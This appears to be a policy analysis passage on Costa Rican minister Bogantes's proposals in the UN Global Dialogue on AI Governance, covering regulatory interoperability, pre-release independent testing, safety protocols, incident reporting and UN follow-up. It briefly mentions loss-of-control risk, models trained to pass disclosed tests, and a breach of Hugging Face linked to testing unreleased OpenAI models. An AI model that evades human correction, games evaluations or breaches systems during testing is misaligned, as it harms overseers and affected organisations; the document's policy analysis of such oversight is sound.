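She cited an Estonian project that is developing identity and registry frameworks for agents and a public sector pilot. But none of the six requirements is among the five items for 2027, so the proposal sets no deadline for one of its more urgent problems. Dubai Cable's representative told the same session that businesses were already deploying agents.

### Two meanings of transparency

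In the same session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, gave an example that tests the first of the five items. He said that transparency in an ISO standard means a model's results should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means a company can supply sufficient evidence, including system logs. The broad intent is the same, but a company can satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

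A maker of diagnostic software might show a doctor why its program flagged a scan, yet keep no usable logs. If two regulators agreed only on the word "transparency", a certificate from one could mislead the other. Infosys had tried to match such rules with an AI model and found it harder than expected. Ahmed concluded that a shared taxonomy was not enough and that people had to compare the rules two or three levels down, control by control. His example holds even though his company operates in many countries and has an interest in lower compliance costs.

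Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. Japan has been working with Southeast Asian countries, particularly Singapore, to compare the G7's framework for advanced AI with that of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The G7 framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, includes a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Iida reported some gaps but many more similarities, and attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences. He thought other countries and regions could repeat the exercise.

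The two accounts are compatible because Iida compared frameworks that let companies decide how to comply, while Ahmed compared detailed requirements that companies must meet with evidence. It is much easier to agree that developers should assess risks than to agree on which log file proves they did. Iida also didn't count the gaps, and knowing that a gap has a cultural cause does not close it. His comparison supports Bogantes's belief that countries can connect different rules without making them uniform. But since she wants proof, her proposal will have to connect requirements as detailed as those Ahmed compared.

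Her opening list partly allows for this because it includes consistent documentation as well as terminology. She was more explicit in her closing remarks, where she called common definitions and "granular mapping between legal requirements, technical controls, and compliance evidence" essential. She also said that shared incident reports could keep a failure in one country from recurring elsewhere, and she called for independent evaluation throughout a system's life.

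These closing points summarize the session, so they are weaker evidence of her own priorities than the opening speech. For example, she warned that fragmented rules let companies move to places with weaker oversight, a point the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had made that morning. But her main message, that effective governance depends "not on uniformity, but on our ability to connect different approaches", was the same as in her speech. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes this point in slightly different words.

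The Dialogue's overall co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later identified four areas of emerging agreement. One is the need for cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is close to her theme but doesn't commit anyone to any of her five items. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

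## The AI risks she names and the safety rules she proposes

Until September 2026, Bogantes described the danger of AI mainly as exclusion, in which a few countries and companies build the technology and everyone else has to adapt to it. That month she and Rebecca Finlay, her co-chair in Geneva, published an article that discusses loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism and proposes three rules for AI developers. It is the fullest set of safety proposals she has signed, but much of it resembles what Finlay had already said in Geneva.

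### Her earlier warnings

At a private roundtable with two foreign policy groups, Bogantes said that a small group of people often develops technology, and she questioned how inclusive the result could be. The Inter-American Dialogue's *Private Roundtable with Minister Bogantes of Costa Rica* dates the event to 2 October but omits the year.

She also recalled that she took office in the aftermath of the largest cyberattack in Costa Rica's history. It paralysed health care, law enforcement and other public services, and the government declared a national emergency. Costa Rica has since limited some public bids to countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. She did not link the attack to AI, but it makes cyberattacks the most concrete of the dangers in the later article.

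On a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Bogantes said, "Let's start innovating first, and let's then regulate it," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026). She compared the more than $200 billion that five large technology companies had invested in innovation in a year with Costa Rica's GDP of $100 billion. Costa Rica spends 0.30% of its GDP on innovation, she said, against an OECD average of 2.7%. She made an exception for data, and wanted countries to discuss privacy, governance and the value of data, which may be all that some of them can offer AI developers.

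Seven months later she signed an article that calls for a safety test before release. The two positions are compatible if the first is about Costa Rican start-ups and the second is about the foreign companies that build the most powerful models. But she has not drawn that distinction, and the article makes no exception for small firms.

### What the article reports and what it endorses

*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes and Finlay, 2026) opens with other people's warnings about AI. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development, citing risks that included loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Days earlier, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, had told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that AI was a new threat to an already shaky financial system.

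The two authors pass on the company heads' warnings without assessing them. They don't estimate the likelihood of a loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system, and they don't explain how AI might help a bioterrorist. They write that they receive the warnings "with wariness, but not with surprise". They do explicitly agree that the world needs common rules.

Under their rules, a developer might have to wait for test results before releasing a model, but it could train the next one in the meantime. They do not call for a slowdown, and they ask for much less than the executives did.

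They say the most about financial risk. They write that many institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so one exploited weakness can spread rapidly. If several Costa Rican banks screened payments with the same model, a thief who learned to fool it at one bank could try the same trick at the others. In Geneva, Bogantes had raised a similar concern about concentration. No known statement by her alone addresses bioterrorism or loss of control.

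La Nación published the article in Spanish on 27 September with a new headline that translates as "AI is advancing faster than its rules: the challenge facing the UN". The opening makes the same points as the English version. The photo caption adds that the time to act is running out, but newspaper editors usually write captions and headlines, so this is weak evidence of her own view.

### A new model under the three rules

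Bogantes and Finlay set out their rules for developers in two sentences:

- Independent testers should check a new AI system against agreed thresholds of what it can do before the developer releases it.
- Developers should publish their safety protocols.
- Incidents after deployment should be subject to clear monitoring and reporting.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could do serious harm without stronger safeguards. One example would be the ability to break into a company's network without human help.

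Suppose a company in California finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The first rule would require someone outside the company to test it, but doesn't specify who. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But US policy leaves such access voluntary. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The company could also hire a private laboratory, but one that depends on the company's fees is less independent than the rule seems to require.

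The tester then needs a threshold, and the article doesn't specify who has to agree on it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which the article cites elsewhere, companies promised to set thresholds for their own models. A company that sets its own threshold has an obvious reason to make it lenient. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested an alternative, a common testing framework that the UN's scientific panel would develop with regulators. The panel could probably say what a model can do, but how much risk is too much is a political question, and the panel's co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations.

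Read literally, the rule requires a company to test its model but not to pass the test, so a company whose model crosses the threshold could publish the bad result and release the model anyway. Bogantes and Finlay surely mean more than this. They could want the company to add safeguards and repeat the test, to give the model only to vetted customers, or to abandon it, but they don't say which, and they don't name an authority that could enforce any of these. Costa Rica's bill 24.484 is more definite, since it would let the ministry suspend a system's operation in the country.

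The choice matters most for models that anyone can download. If testers find a danger after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off. It can't switch off copies that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous model of this kind.

The second rule would require the company to publish its safety protocol, which might describe how it tests a model for hacking ability and how it responds if the model has it. Outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its promises. But a protocol with every detail of the tests could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. Bogantes and Finlay do not make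 that distinction.

The third rule would require a report if, a month after release, a bank in San José discovered that someone had used the model to break into its systems. But it is unclear whether the bank or the developer should write the report, who should receive it, and how serious a failure must be to require one. These details determine whether reports from different places are comparable. New York and California have already had to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

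The third rule also applies too late to cover some failures. In July 2026 a test of unreleased OpenAI models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither a test before release nor incident reports after deployment would have covered the breach, because the models were not yet on the market. A rule for the most capable models would have to apply while the developer is still testing them or using them internally.

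### Four requests to the UN

Later in the article, Bogantes and Finlay propose what they call "no regret" actions for the UN, steps without a downside that it could take immediately.

They want a formal channel that brings the scientific panel's evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations before the next meeting in May 2027. They write that scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to one another. This is somewhat overstated, because the panel presented its report to the Dialogue in Geneva and its next annual report is to inform the second meeting. Still, presenting a report does not establish a procedure for using its findings in negotiations.

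The channel could, however, give governments influence over the scientists' findings. Governments help choose the questions that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, examines. They also approve its summaries for policymakers, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a related dispute over the AI panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Bogantes and Finlay ask for evidence to flow to the diplomats, which need not give governments a say over the findings. The UN could reduce the risk by letting diplomats question the scientists in public but not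 edit their reports.

The authors also ask the UN for a common safety baseline, grounded in human rights law and built from existing texts. They list the OECD AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the 2024 safety commitments, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and technical standards from ISO and the US standards agency NIST. Using existing texts would save years of drafting. But the OECD and UNESCO texts mainly advise governments, while the Hiroshima code and the 2024 commitments are for companies. Almost all of these texts are voluntary, and a baseline made from them would stay voluntary until countries wrote it into law.

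The article gives Costa Rica's own strategy as an example of the approach. The strategy may be a good model for involving civil society, industry and academia in the drafting, but it has no penalties.

A trust fund, similar to the one that supports the IPCC, would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money attend the talks. This is the request that most clearly fits what Bogantes had said before September.

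Finally, a small group of countries would pilot cross-border regulatory sandboxes and share the results. The pilots would follow the example of the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators in different countries test new products together. Costa Rica and Chile, for example, could each supervise a trial of the same diagnostic program in one hospital and compare the errors. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had proposed such sandboxes in Geneva, according to the United Nations transcript, and Bogantes repeated the idea in her closing remarks. Sandboxes suit products with a defined use, but they are a poor way to find out whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would therefore not supply the independent testers that the first rule requires.

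Other requests in the article also go back to Geneva, where Finlay asked for a closer connection between the panel and the Dialogue, and for a shared baseline that builds on existing commitments. She credited Bogantes with making the point about the baseline clearly. It is therefore hard to tell who contributed what to the article, but the baseline, at least, seems to come from both of them.

None of the four requests would require the Californian company to have its model tested. That would take a law in a country where the company operates or sells, or a treaty that such countries join.

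### Doubts about the UN route

Joris de Mooij writes in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that having every country take part gives the UN legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Bogantes and Finlay write that 170 countries met in Geneva, whereas CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 country delegations. Either way, a very large number of countries would have to agree on a threshold for hacking ability.

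Some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the Geneva talks abstract. They noted that the General Assembly has given the panel a three-year mandate but has authorised only one more Dialogue. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, took part at working level, and its delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth. Participants in the July discussion expected little of substance from the UN unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues.

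Priorities differ too. In consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Before these criticisms appeared, Finlay (2026) conceded in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the UN is imperfect but argued that no other body has its international reach. Her best example is aviation. In 1944 governments created what became the UN's aviation agency to replace a patchwork of national rules, and accident rates fell dramatically over time. Aviation shows that rivals can share safety rules when each needs the others' airports, but it is less clear that the United States and China need each other's AI models in the same way.

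Bogantes does not appear to have replied separately to these critics. The article she signed acknowledges "the constraints of working at the UN level", and its requests are modest enough to fit within them. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. Compiling a baseline from existing texts would fit that role.

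### What the UN has done since September

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

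| Subject | Bogantes and Finlay, September | Guterres, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent tests against agreed thresholds before release | Common approaches to testing, with independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |
| Disclosure | Published safety protocols | Basic transparency requirements |
| Incidents | Monitoring and reporting after deployment | More openness about serious incidents and near misses |
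| Poorer countries | A trust fund for taking part in talks | A proposed global fund for building AI capacity |

The overlap is large, but it doesn't show that the article influenced Guterres. In Geneva, he had already urged countries to align how they test systems and measure risk, according to the United Nations text of his speech. His call is broader on incidents, because a near miss could include a failure that a developer catches before release. It is also only a call to start talks, and he leaves office at the end of December.

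Two other leaders addressed enforcement. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale.

Costa Rica, with five million people, has little power to impose such conditions alone. In New Delhi, Bogantes said that the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have 650 million people, and that like-minded countries in a region should negotiate together. A bloc of that size could refuse to buy models that had not passed an independent test, but she has not publicly proposed this.
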